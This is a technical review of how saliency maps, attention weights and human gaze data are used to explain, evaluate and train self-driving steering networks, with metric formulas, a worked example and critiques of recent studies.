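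The averaging step suits classification better than steering. A cat's position in an image doesn't change its label, but a lane line may push the steering in opposite directions depending on which side of the image it is on. If the gradients are +0.001 on the left and −0.001 on the right, they average to zero, and the lane-line feature disappears from the map even though the network depends on it. The usual version of Grad-CAM also discards negative values. If right turns count as positive, as in PilotNet, the map then shows only what pushes the car to the right, and researchers need to repeat the calculation with −ŷ to see what pushes it to the left.

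### Soft attention weights

Some networks have a kind of map built in. In Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, a planner developed at Waymo divides its input into regions and computes a score sᵢ for each. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights αᵢ of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies each region's features fᵢ by its weight and passes the result, αᵢfᵢ, to later layers. The weights are therefore part of the network's computation, whereas a saliency map is computed afterwards.

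Attention weights look more trustworthy than they are. The weights always add up to 1, so something gets a high weight even when nothing in the scene matters. A high weight on a region whose features are close to zero passes on almost nothing, and later layers may not use what they receive. Each region's features can also contain information from well outside it, since earlier layers combine neighbouring parts of the image. In 2017, Kim and Canny responded to some of these problems by masking attended regions to find out which ones affected the steering.

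When Kim and Bansal added ordinary attention to an existing planner, the maps highlighted nearly everything that might matter, and the planner became less accurate. They then compressed the attended features into one short list of numbers, which forced the network to be selective. The maps became much sparser, often picking out a few vehicles, and accuracy improved slightly. But lane geometry was hard to compress, so they sent it to the planner through a second branch that the attention map does not cover. The planner may therefore be using the lanes even when the road surface is dark on the map. This is a smaller version of a problem they criticise in an earlier model, which took the whole scene as an extra input, so its attention map might not show what caused its behaviour.

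### Randomisation checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They showed that an edge detector, which uses no network or training, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. This matters especially for driving because lane lines are among the sharpest edges in a road image, so an edge detector would highlight them and its output would look sensible.

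In their first check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. A method meant to explain the network should give a different map once the network has lost what it learned. In their second check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. That network performs at chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels. For a driving network, the equivalent would be to shuffle the recorded steering values among the images.

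Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed however many layers were randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when the comparison took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the output. The outline remained because Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, which adds the picture's outlines to the map whatever the network has learned. Someone judging by eye could therefore have mistaken the random network's map for a real explanation.

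Adebayo and colleagues did not test VisualBackProp, but part of the result follows from its formula. With PilotNet, the first three layers to be randomised would be the fully connected ones, and randomising them would not change the map. Randomising the convolutional layers probably would, given how much the maps changed during training.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls passing these checks the bare minimum for an explanation method. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods tested in 2018 as fully passing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both checks to networks that locate objects in an image.

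The most serious complication comes from *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which reports that the results of these checks depend on the images and the task. It uses pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the right object and its maps differed from those of a random network. If a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else there. A fair check of a driving network would therefore need scenes with several strong edges, only some of which are relevant to steering.

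Even a clear pass on the randomisation test proves little about faithfulness. A method that generated random noise from the network's weights would pass, since new weights would produce new noise. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That goes too far, because low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights, not that they reflect them correctly.

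### How recent studies read their maps

Researchers still draw conclusions about driving networks by looking at saliency maps. Razzaq and Zhao (2026), in *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning*, compared five attention-based networks in CarRacing, a simple driving game. All five chose the recorded steering action about 80% of the time, but when they drove the car themselves, NAC stayed close to the middle of the track while others drifted or left it. Razzaq and Zhao then made Grad-CAM maps and reported that NAC and another network, ContiFormer, consistently attended to "the road's horizon". They took this as a sign of stable, relevant focus, and interpreted weaker highlighting in two other networks as reduced confidence.

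The Farama Foundation's *Car Racing* page describes CarRacing as a top-down view of a track, which has no horizon, so the phrase presumably means the stretch of track furthest ahead. The page also describes a strip of indicators below the track, including the steering wheel's position. Unless researchers crop out the strip, a network could use it as a shortcut, predicting the next steering action from the current one. The paper reports no measure of how much highlighting fell on the track ahead and no randomisation check. It also gives no evidence that faint highlighting means low confidence, and the brightness of a Grad-CAM map depends partly on the scale of the gradients.

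The study's robustness test is more informative about cues than the maps are. When the game changed the colour and texture of the background but kept the shape of the track, NAC succeeded in 70% of episodes, ContiFormer in 55%, and each of the other models in less than 50%. This suggests that NAC relies less on background appearance than the other models do. The result is consistent with the reading of the maps but doesn't depend on it.

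The paper also mentions the horizon in its description of the task, before presenting any maps. A follow-up, *Neuronal Stochastic Attention Circuit (NSAC) for Probabilistic Representation Learning* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2026), also describes the task as relating the road horizon to steering, then plots the network's internal values along a test track. One of these values falls below −0.10 in left turns and rises above 0.10 in right turns. Any working steering network must have some internal values that vary with the steering, so the plot does not show which part of the image produced them.

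In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) set out to adapt PilotNet from American roads to Australian ones, where traffic keeps left. They trained it on either original or mirrored American images, then either tested it directly or trained it further on 30,000 frames from Australian highways. To quantify the saliency of each version, they averaged its Integrated Gradients maps over a random set of test images and measured how much saliency fell to the left of the lane, inside it and to its right.

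| PilotNet's training | Steering error (mean squared) | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American images | 343.59 | 25.3% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| Mirrored American images | 930.03 | 74.97% | 21% | 4.42% |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 41.16% | 48.46% | 10.3% |
| Mirrored, then Australian | 3.51 | 53.35% | 27% | 19.2% |

Mehraban and colleagues interpret the leftward shift in the last row as adaptation to left-hand traffic. But the network with by far the most saliency on the left, trained only on mirrored images, had the worst steering error. They suggest that it overcompensated, perhaps by using mirrored signs. That may be true, but then only the steering error distinguishes whether a high share on the left is adaptation or a fault. A second, deeper network showed the same pattern after training on mirrored images alone, with 64.92% of its saliency on the left and a very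 large steering error.

It is also unclear what share a well-adapted network should have. The study includes no measurements of Australian drivers, and the research on peripheral vision suggests that people centre the car better with markings on both sides. The left-hand region runs from the edge of the image to the left lane line, so a network could have a high share there without using the line itself.

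All four networks also had some saliency in the background. Mehraban and colleagues masked out the sky, trees and surrounding objects before calculating the shares in the table because they considered these irrelevant to driving. Masking makes the comparison between left and right cleaner, but it also removes the areas where a shortcut would be most likely to show up. If a network had been steering by a row of trees beside the road, the shares would not have included the saliency on those trees.

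## Scoring a network's map against human gaze

Mehraban and colleagues had no data from drivers to show where a network's saliency should fall. Many researchers fill this gap with a gaze map, made by smoothing human drivers' recorded eye fixations over an image, and calculate how closely the network's saliency map agrees with it. This score measures plausibility, because the calculation does not use the network's steering. It can also be misleadingly high, because drivers look at the same part of the view so often that a map drawn without seeing the road will match their gaze fairly well.

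### Gaze recorded in the car

*Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (Palazzi, Abati and colleagues, 2017) describes DR(eye)VE, a widely used dataset recorded in real cars. It covers eight drivers over 74 five-minute sequences, or about 555,000 video frames. The drivers wore eye-tracking glasses while a roof camera filmed the road. Software matched features between the two views to transfer each gaze point to the roof camera's video.

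Only one driver saw each scene, and a driver looks at only one place at a time, so a single frame would give a map with a single spot. The team combined the gaze points from 25 frames, about a second of driving, after shifting each one to its matching position in the middle frame. They blurred each point into a small round patch and kept the highest value at every pixel, so two quick glances at a traffic light stay visible next to a longer look at the road.

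This method has the advantage that the people were driving and had to deal with whatever happened on the road. But the recordings also include much that is unrelated to driving. In about 20% of the frames, the gaze map correlated poorly with the average for that drive, and the team sorted these frames by hand. In some, the driver was turning, overtaking or changing lanes. In others, the driver was looking at an advertisement, or the eye tracker had failed. Some deviations depended on the individual, since a driver who is new to a road may read a sign that a regular ignores. Because each scene has only one driver, researchers cannot average out such differences.

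### Gaze recorded in the laboratory

Routine driving also contains few emergencies. *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-A, a collection of 1,232 dashcam clips, each about ten seconds long and showing a car braking in a busy area. The clips average 4.4 cars per frame, compared with 1.0 in DR(eye)VE. Forty-five people with more than a year of driving experience watched 200 clips each on a screen. They imagined they were driving instructors and pressed a key whenever they would have warned the student. At least four people watched each clip, and the team merged their gaze into one map per frame. Merging makes one viewer's glance at a building fainter and lets a map show several important objects at once.

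To compare the two methods, the team also showed laboratory viewers 200 clips from DR(eye)VE. The original in-car maps covered significantly fewer of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the scene than the laboratory maps did. The team then laid both kinds of map over the same clips and asked 32 people which better matched where a good driver would look. They chose the laboratory map in 71% of trials.

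Xia and colleagues are right not to conclude that laboratory maps are better in general. Steering affects where people look, and the viewers were not steering. Someone who doesn't have to keep a car in its lane also has more time to look at pedestrians. A map merged from four people's gaze may not match where any one driver would have looked.

### A collection with reasons attached

Gaze maps show where people looked but not what they were looking at or why. In *Where, What, Why*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to add this information. Their W3DA collection takes 69,980 samples from DR(eye)VE, BDD-A and two other collections, one of which covers traffic accidents. They favoured moments when gaze shifted, because drivers following another car look at much the same place for long stretches. Each sample has a description of what the driver attended to, averaging 5 words, and an explanation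 of why, averaging 24.

A vision-language model, not the drivers, drafted the reasons from the image, the gaze map and details such as the weather, and experts corrected them. The reasons are educated guesses about why someone might look there, and a network that reproduces them has learned to make similar guesses. The descriptions of what drivers looked at may also be wrong. Ke, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Scene to Object*, argue that a model given the image and the gaze map together tends to describe eye-catching objects that the driver never looked at. They relabelled most of the collection, checking each described object against the gaze map. The average gaze intensity inside the described objects rose from 0.18 to 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1.

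### Five agreement scores

*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) analyses eight ways of scoring a map against gaze. Driving studies mostly use five of them. In the formulas below, P is the network's map and H is the human gaze map. Each sums to 1 over all positions i, and P̄ and H̄ are their means.

- Similarity (SIM) is the overlap between the two maps, from 0 to 1: SIM = Σ min(Pᵢ, Hᵢ).
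- The correlation coefficient (CC) is 1 when the maps rise and fall together and −1 when they do the opposite: CC = Σ(Pᵢ − P̄)(Hᵢ − H̄) / √(Σ(Pᵢ − P̄)² × Σ(Hᵢ − H̄)²).
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit: KL = Σ Hᵢ ln(Hᵢ/Pᵢ).
- Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) is the average height of the network's map at the F points where people fixated, counted in standard deviations σ above the map's mean: NSS = (1/F) Σ (P at fixation − P̄)/σ.
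- The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the network's map has a higher value at a randomly chosen fixation than at a randomly chosen other location, with ties counting as half. A map with no information scores 0.5.

The first three compare smoothed maps, while NSS and AUC need the original fixation points. Xia and colleagues could calculate only KL and CC on DR(eye)VE because its creators had not released the fixation points. Researchers must also choose how far to blur each point when smoothing, which can change the scores significantly. They usually choose one degree of visual angle, which roughly covers both the area a person sees sharply and the error of the eye tracker.

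The scores can also rank the same maps in different orders. *FSDAM* (Hamid, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares several networks trained to predict gaze on BDD-A. DeepLabV3 had the highest AUC, at 0.97, but a KL divergence of 9.62, compared with 1.13 for the best network. AUC depends only on the order of the values in a map, whereas KL rises steeply when a map has almost nothing in a place where people looked. If 5% of human gaze falls on a region and the network's map gives it 0.0001, that region adds 0.05 × ln(500) = 0.31 to the divergence but lowers similarity by only 0.05. The ranking also depends on which version of AUC is used. DeepLabV3's 0.97 comes from a version that compares fixations with all the pixels nobody fixated. In another version, which draws the comparison pixels at random, it scored 0.75, the lowest of the networks trained on the full dataset.

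### A worked example

Suppose a road image has four equal-sized regions: the left lane line, the road ahead, the right lane line and the sky. A driver's gaze divides among them as (0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05). A network that steers by the lane lines produces a saliency map of (0.40, 0.20, 0.35, 0.05), which we assume is perfectly faithful. For comparison, we use a fixed map of (0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10), which peaks in the middle of every image.

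The network's similarity to the driver is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.35. For the fixed map, it is 0.05 + 0.70 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.85. The network's KL divergence is

0.05 ln(0.05/0.40) + 0.85 ln(0.85/0.20) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.35) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.05) = −0.10 + 1.23 − 0.10 + 0 = 1.03,

while the fixed map's is only 0.06. For the other scores, let the driver make 20 fixations, with 17 on the road ahead and one on each of the other regions, and draw the comparison locations for AUC evenly from all four.

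| Score | Better when | Network steering by lane lines | Fixed centre map |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM | higher | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| KL | lower | 1.03 | 0.06 |
| CC | higher | −0.21 | 1.00 |
| NSS | higher | −0.29 | 1.39 |
| AUC | higher | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The fixed map scores better than the network on every metric. Its correlation with the driver's map is perfect because its values rise and fall exactly as the driver's do, but over a smaller range. The network scores below chance on AUC because it uses a cue that drivers also use but rarely look at.

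### Baselines

A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a map that ignores the image. The simplest baseline is a blob in the centre of the image. A stronger one is the average of all the gaze maps in the training data, which in driving peaks near the road's vanishing point.

Palazzi and colleagues trained a network to predict where drivers look and compared it with both baselines. On the whole test set, the central blob had a CC of 0.40, the average map 0.51 and the network 0.56. The average map had a KL divergence of 1.60 and the network 1.40. The network's advantage over the average map was much larger on frames where the driver looked away from the usual place to do something such as turn or overtake. On those frames, the average map fell to a CC of 0.22 and a KL of 2.35, while the network scored 0.41 and 1.80. An older type of network in the same comparison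 had learned little beyond the average map. Its predictions differed from that map by a KL of just 0.11, but from the drivers' gaze by 1.77.

A network can do worse than the average map on one score and better on another. Xia and colleagues used their laboratory data to test an earlier network that had been trained on in-car gaze. Its KL was worse than the average map's, at 1.95 against 1.50, but its CC was slightly better, at 0.50 against 0.46. If a study had reported only one of these scores, a reader could have concluded that the network was better or worse than the average map, depending on which score it was.

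The baseline also has to match the driving conditions. In DR(eye)VE, gaze converges on the vanishing point as the car speeds up, and the average map fits drivers' gaze better in rain (a KL of 1.53) than in sun (1.75). A network tested mostly on fast or wet roads would therefore get better scores without learning anything more.

Two scores build the baseline in. Information gain measures, in bits, how much better a map predicts fixations than a baseline map B does:

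IG = Σ Hᵢ (log₂ Pᵢ − log₂ Bᵢ)

If B is the fixed map in the worked example, the fixed map scores 0, as it should, and the lane-line network scores about −1.4. Shuffled AUC uses places where people fixated in other images as its comparison points, so a general preference for the centre doesn't raise a map's score. If those fixations are distributed as the fixed map predicts, the fixed map's AUC falls from 0.80 to about 0.58, close to chance, and the network's rises from 0.40 to 0.48. Both corrections show that the fixed map's high scores mean little, but neither rewards the network for using the lane lines, because the data don't record the driver's use of them.

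People do not agree perfectly with each other about where to look, which limits the score a network can reasonably get. Researchers can estimate this ceiling by splitting the viewers of an image into two groups and scoring one group's gaze map against the other's. Suppose a second group of viewers in the worked example had a gaze map of (0.10, 0.75, 0.05, 0.10). Its similarity to the original would be 0.90, so the fixed map's 0.85 would already be close to the ceiling. Researchers cannot estimate the ceiling from DR(eye)VE because each scene has only one driver. They can estimate it from BDD-A, but some clips have only four viewers, which leaves two in each group. The image benchmark that Bylinskii and colleagues use has 39 viewers.

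### Whether human-like maps are more faithful

Agreement with human gaze would be more useful if human-like maps also tended to be faithful. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the two properties separately for two networks that detect vehicles and people in road images, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN. They trained both on 69,400 images from BDD-100K, the driving video collection from which BDD-A also comes. An eye tracker then recorded the gaze of 49 people as they looked for vehicles in one set of 160 test images, and of 27 people as they did the same in a second set of 160.

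The team made saliency maps with Grad-CAM, a variant called Grad-CAM++, and new versions of both that skip the averaging of gradients over the image. For plausibility, they measured how well each map correlated with the human gaze map and how large the average difference was. For faithfulness, they used two intervention tests:

- In the deletion test, they replaced the highest-scoring parts of the image with random colours, a little at a time, and recorded how far the network's confidence in its detections fell.
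- In the insertion test, they started with a black image, added the highest-scoring parts first, and recorded how far the confidence rose.

The new versions matched human gaze better than the originals. When the human gaze maps were themselves scored as if they were explanations of the networks, they were more faithful than the saliency maps in most cases in the insertion test, even though the viewers knew nothing about the networks. The deletion test gave the same result for YOLOv5s. For Faster R-CNN, the new saliency maps did better than human gaze on the deletion test, but Liu and colleagues distrust this result because the maps were broken into small fragments, which can distort the score.

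They conclude that people and detectors probably use similar features, which the saliency methods fail to capture. On individual images, though, a map's plausibility, or how human it looks, was a poor guide to its faithfulness. In the insertion test, the correlation between the two was 0.09 for Faster R-CNN and 0.18 for YOLOv5s, so plausibility accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in faithfulness. In the deletion test, both correlations were slightly negative and could easily have arisen by chance.

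The team repeated the comparison with two networks that classify everyday pictures. This time, human gaze maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps, reversing the earlier result. People may need only one telling detail to name an object, while the networks may use other details.

In a second study, Liu and colleagues adjusted the saliency method, fitting eight parameters so that its maps would resemble human gaze. The parameters controlled blurring and the weighting of positive and negative values. The new maps were more plausible for both vehicle detection and classification. They were also generally more faithful for detection, but usually slightly less faithful for classification.

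Most of the improvement in detection came from the blurring. For YOLOv5s, blurring alone raised the correlation with human gaze from 0.36 to 0.67 and the insertion score from 0.010 to 0.081, while the full method reached 0.69 and 0.084. For Faster R-CNN, blurring alone gave a slightly higher insertion score than the full method. This suggests that human gaze maps may have done so well because they are smooth. Researchers smooth gaze maps, so inserting their top-scoring parts reveals a whole piece of a car, whereas a speckled saliency map reveals scattered pixels from which a detector can recognise very little. People and detectors may still share features, but a control map with a smooth blob on every vehicle would test how much of the result depends on smoothness.

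The finding may not carry over to steering either, because some agreement is almost guaranteed for vehicles but not for lane edges. A vehicle detector has to use the pixels of vehicles, and people asked to find vehicles look at them.

### Judging maps by eye

Many papers show a few maps for the reader to see that they look sensible, either instead of reporting scores or alongside them. Ke and colleagues tested how well people can make this kind of judgement. They showed 20 people with varying driving experience 60 real gaze maps from W3DA and 60 maps that their own network predicted for the same scenes. Each person saw every map laid over its scene and decided whether it came from a human driver, which gave 2,400 judgements.

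They recognised the real maps as human only 55.86% of the time. They took the generated maps for human 88.22% of the time.

Ke and colleagues describe the first figure as slightly better than chance and a sign of basic, reliable intuition. But the raters answered "human" for about 72% of all the maps, and someone who gave that answer equally often without looking would have been right about 72% of the real ones. Overall, the raters were correct only about a third of the time, well below chance. They could evidently see a difference between the two kinds of map, but they mistook the generated ones for the human ones.

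One plausible reason is that real gaze includes glances at scenery, tracker errors and long looks at nothing in particular, whereas the network's maps tended to be compact and centred on relevant objects. The raters were also told to judge whether each map fitted the logic of a real driver, which could lead them to favour maps that looked sensible. Xia and colleagues' participants likewise preferred the laboratory maps to the gaze of people who were actually driving. In an earlier test by Palazzi and colleagues, 50 people watched clips that were sharp only around the supposed point of gaze, and they identified its source correctly roughly 55% of the time. People could barely tell the difference in that test, but the 2026 test suggests that they can be consistently wrong.

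This study used 20 raters and one network, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, anyone who looks at a driving network's saliency map and concludes that the network attends to the road like a person has a serious problem, because real human gaze failed the same inspection 44% of the time.

The way a map is drawn adds to the problem. Bylinskii and colleagues note that contrast strongly affects how people perceive a map, and that people mostly compare the brightest spots and overlook small values. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) converts several gaze-predicting models into probability maps, then draws the best map from each model for each score. Maps drawn from different models for the same score looked more alike than maps drawn from one model for different scores. When two published maps look different, the reason may therefore be that the teams optimised for different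 scores.

### Gaze-like attention without gaze training

General vision-language models can produce human-like maps even though their training doesn't typically include eye movements. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 on 4,887 everyday scenes. Zhang told the models either to search for an object, such as a bottle, or to study the scene for a memory test, and they replied with the coordinates of the places they would examine. Zhang collected 20 replies per image, smoothed the points into a map and compared it with the gaze of ten people who had done the same task.

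When the object was present, the maps correlated with human gaze at 0.73 for Qwen and 0.70 for Gemma, partly because both the maps and human gaze focus on the object. When it was absent, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.40, so the maps also reflected, to some extent, where people would expect to find it. For the memory task, the correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.48. Changing the instruction changed the maps in much the way it changes human gaze. With the object present, Qwen's search maps correlated at only 0.15 with the gaze of people memorising the scene.

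These maps come from the models' answers, so they show that a model can predict where a person would look, but not which parts of the image the model relied on. Zhang also built maps from the attention weights inside the models. These matched human gaze less well, though they still shifted with the task. Zhang chose which layers to read by checking which ones agreed best with people on 54 pilot images, which favored even this weaker match.

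Zhang warns that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism, and the results contain some evidence of a difference. During search, the order of the models' points had almost no relation to the order in which people looked. People favoured the centre of the image in both tasks, but the models did so only in the memory task.

A driving network built on such a model may therefore have had a human-like map before any training on driving. A high agreement score would then reflect general knowledge about scenes and might have little to do with how the network steers. Comparing the network's map with one from the same model before driving training would help show whether this is the case.

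The evidence on driving scenes is less impressive so far. Hamid, Akbar and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model*, asked LLaVA, an older model, to describe shifts of gaze in BDD-A. Two experts gave its descriptions an average of 1.25 out of 5. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised this to 2.83, so much of the problem may have been that the original prompt didn't make clear what kind of answer was expected. Fine-tuning on 80 examples raised it only a little further, to 3.27.

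## Training a network to look where drivers look

Besides using gaze maps to score driving networks, researchers can train networks on them, usually to improve their driving. Recordings show what the driver did but not why, and gaze may indicate which part of the scene mattered. A network trained on gaze maps usually matches human gaze more closely, but because it was trained to do so, the match is much weaker evidence about the cues it uses.

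### Masking the image

The simplest method is to darken the parts of the image where a driver would not look. Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues (2019), in *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents*, recorded 2.7 hours of people driving in the simulator CARLA, wearing virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. The team trained one network to predict this gaze, then used its maps to mask the images from which other networks learned to drive. With I for the image, F for the predicted gaze map and pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the masks were:

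hard mask = I × F

soft mask = λI + (1 − λ)(I × F)

The hard mask blacks out regions where F is zero, while a soft mask with λ = 0.5 leaves them at half brightness. As a control, one network received images masked with the average gaze map, which was the same for every scene. Another network had two branches, one for raw images and one for hard-masked images, and combined their features. The team measured the error in steering, throttle, brake and speed on 150,000 recorded frames.

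| Images the network received | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.0153 |
| Soft mask | 0.0162 |
| Hard mask | 0.0168 |
| Average gaze mask | 0.0385 |
| Raw and hard mask, in two branches | 0.0114 |

The hard mask removed much of the image but raised the error only slightly, while the average gaze mask more than doubled the error. This is good evidence that gaze picks out regions useful for driving, and that it has to vary with the scene to do so.

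The two-branch network's 25.5% improvement over raw images is harder to interpret. The team did not test a two-branch network without gaze, so the extra layers may account for some of the improvement. The gaze predictor also processed short video sequences and the motion between frames, while the driving networks received one frame and the car's speed, so the masks may have passed on information about movement.

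A network that receives only hard-masked images cannot use anything in the blacked-out regions, but the two-branch network can, because its other branch receives the whole image.

### Sharpening the gazed-at regions

Xia, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Periphery-Fovea Multi-Resolution Driving Model guided by Human Attention*, copied the way people see sharply only around the point of gaze. Their model, from the team behind BDD-A, works in four steps:

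1. Shrink each 720 by 1280 frame to 72 by 128 pixels.
2. Predict a human gaze map from the small image.
3. Cut two patches of 240 by 240 pixels from the original frame at places chosen from that map.
4. Combine features from the small image and the patches to predict the car's speed one second later.

Without patches, the average error was 9.6 km/h. Patches at random places raised it to 11.2, patches at the centre lowered it to 9.4, and patches at the two highest points of the gaze map lowered it to 9.1. The best result, 8.5, came from choosing the places at random with probability proportional to predicted gaze, so that the patches moved around more between frames.

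Placing the patches at the gaze peaks instead of the centre therefore improved the result by only 0.3 km/h, while spreading them out gained another 0.6. A fairer control for the best version would draw patches from the average gaze map, which would also spread them out but ignore the scene. Xia and colleagues did not report this control. They found a significantly larger improvement in scenes where the driver had to react to pedestrians, which is expected if gaze peaks fall on urgent objects. But they measured that improvement against the model without patches, so sharper images alone could explain part of it.

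### Adding gaze to the training loss

A third method leaves the image alone and penalises the network when its internal activity doesn't match human gaze. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, add a gaze term to the usual imitation loss:

L = L_imitation + λ L_gaze

The gaze term, L_gaze, is the average squared difference between the recorded gaze map and a map of the network's activations. The activation map is computed by taking the magnitude of each activation in the last convolutional layer, averaging over the feature maps, applying a softmax and enlarging the result to the size of the image. The network needs gaze data only during training, so the gaze map can include places where the driver looked slightly after the image was recorded.

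The team recorded 71 minutes of driving in CARLA, on ten tasks chosen because they seemed likely to produce shortcuts. In closed-loop tests, the gaze term raised the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones. The team also trained networks to play 15 Atari games, both in their normal form and with a planted shortcut, an on-screen indicator of the player's previous action. The gaze term raised scores by an average of 13.0% over plain imitation in the normal games and 27.1% in the games with the indicator.

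Gaze training helped more when the indicator was present, which suggests that it steered the networks away from the indicator. The networks still relied on it somewhat, because even with gaze training they scored lower in 14 of the 15 games when it was present. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also note that they did not design the method for temporal shortcuts, such as repeating the driver's last action.

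They offer a proof that a network would ignore irrelevant features if its internal representation held exactly the information in the gaze map. The proof assumes that drivers never look at such features, though the team accepts that experts do get distracted. A network limited to that information could also hardly drive, since a gaze map shows that the driver looked at a traffic light but not whether the light was red. A useful network has to keep more information than the gaze map contains, so the proof does not cover it.

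Gaze data also miss the near lane lines, because drivers monitor them with peripheral vision. The GABRIL loss discourages activity wherever the driver did not look, so it could make a network less likely to use a cue that drivers use. An earlier loss called CGL avoids this by penalising only a lack of activity where people looked, but it improved the normal Atari scores by just 1.4%.

### FocusDrive: choosing a focus before planning

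Vision-language-action models can state a focus as part of their output. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FocusDrive*, divide the front-camera image into a grid of 34 by 60 patches and let the model pick a patch in the same way that it picks its next word. It then plans as follows:

1. Describe an object that needs attention, such as a red traffic light, or skip this step and the next if nothing does.
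2. Pick the patch that contains the object. The patch's visual features become part of the input for everything the model writes afterwards.
3. State an action, such as slowing down and going straight.
4. Write eight future positions, covering four seconds.

The team first trained the model to name objects and pick their patches, then to produce whole plans. Finally, it had the model write 16 plans for each scene and reinforced those that scored above the average for that scene.

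The paper reports good results for both gaze and planning, but from separately trained models. The gaze model learned from recorded gaze in W3DA, and its maps correlated with human gaze at 0.67 in safety-critical scenes, compared with 0.62 for the earlier network by Ke and colleagues. The planner learned where to focus from labels on 13.1% of the training scenes in NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Software proposed objects, partly based on the path the car later took, and a single annotator chose among them and marked their positions. The labels therefore reflect one person's judgement of what mattered rather than recorded eye movements.

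NAVSIM scores a planned path from 0 to 100 for safety, comfort and progress, and other road users do not react to it. FocusDrive scored 91.1, and a version that reasoned only in text scored 90.2. The team compared more versions before the reinforcement stage:

| Version | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in text, no focus labels | 87.6 |
| Focus given as text coordinates | 88.3 |
| Focus given as a patch's position only | 88.6 |
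| Focus given as a patch with its visual features | 88.9 |

Adding a focus helped, and so did feeding the patch's features back in. These comparisons don't show whether human gaze helps, because no version of the planner was trained on it. They also don't show whether the position of the focus matters. About 89% of the labelled scenes called for slowing down, so the model could have learned to brake whenever it writes a focus, wherever that focus is. Training on the same descriptions with the positions shuffled between scenes would test this.

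A network can learn to select part of the image without human labels. The planner in *GGDriver* (2026) drafts possible paths and uses them to select where to "gaze" next. It learns only from recorded driving and the benchmark's scores.

### What a driving gain shows

If a network drives better after gaze training, the gaze may have supplied useful information, or the network may now use the cues that drivers looked at. The extra loss may also have acted as regularisation. Almost any interference with training can do this by making the training data harder to fit, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on quirks in the data.

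Regularisation explained the whole gain in a well-known case outside driving. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) studied networks that answer questions about pictures. Training a network to be sensitive to the regions people considered important raised its test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. Using random regions instead raised it to 48.1%, and using regions people had considered unimportant raised it to 48.0%. The test questions had a different mix of answers from the training questions, so anything that weakened the network's tendency to guess common answers helped. A simple penalty that used no regions raised accuracy to 48.9%.

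The driving studies differ in how well they rule out regularisation as the explanation. The hard mask's large advantage over the average gaze mask is difficult to explain that way, because both masks removed a similar amount of the image. GABRIL's results are mixed. In the normal Atari games, its 13.0% gain was matched by OREO, a method that hides random objects during training and uses no gaze. With the planted indicator, GABRIL gained 27.1% and OREO only 11.3%, so gaze probably did more than regularise there, though training a version on shuffled gaze would have tested this more directly.

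Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained a network that classifies everyday pictures and included a shuffled control. Knights adjusted only the network's attention layers, using either human gaze maps or the same maps assigned to the wrong pictures. Attention became significantly more human-like with the correct maps than with the shuffled ones, so the network had learned something specific about where people look. Its classification accuracy stayed practically the same. Knights reasonably presents this as a benefit with no loss of performance, but it also means that attention can move towards human gaze with little visible effect on the output.

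### Why trained agreement is weak evidence

Suppose half of a group of driving networks steer by the lane edges and half by a shortcut. Before any gaze training, 60% of the networks that use the lane edges agree closely with human gaze, as do 20% of those that use the shortcut. A network with close agreement then has a 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% chance of using the lane edges. Now suppose gaze training brings 95% of both kinds into close agreement without changing what they steer by. The chance falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95) = 50%, the same as for a network picked at random. In practice, the training may also switch some networks from the shortcut to the lane edges, but the agreement score can't show whether it did.

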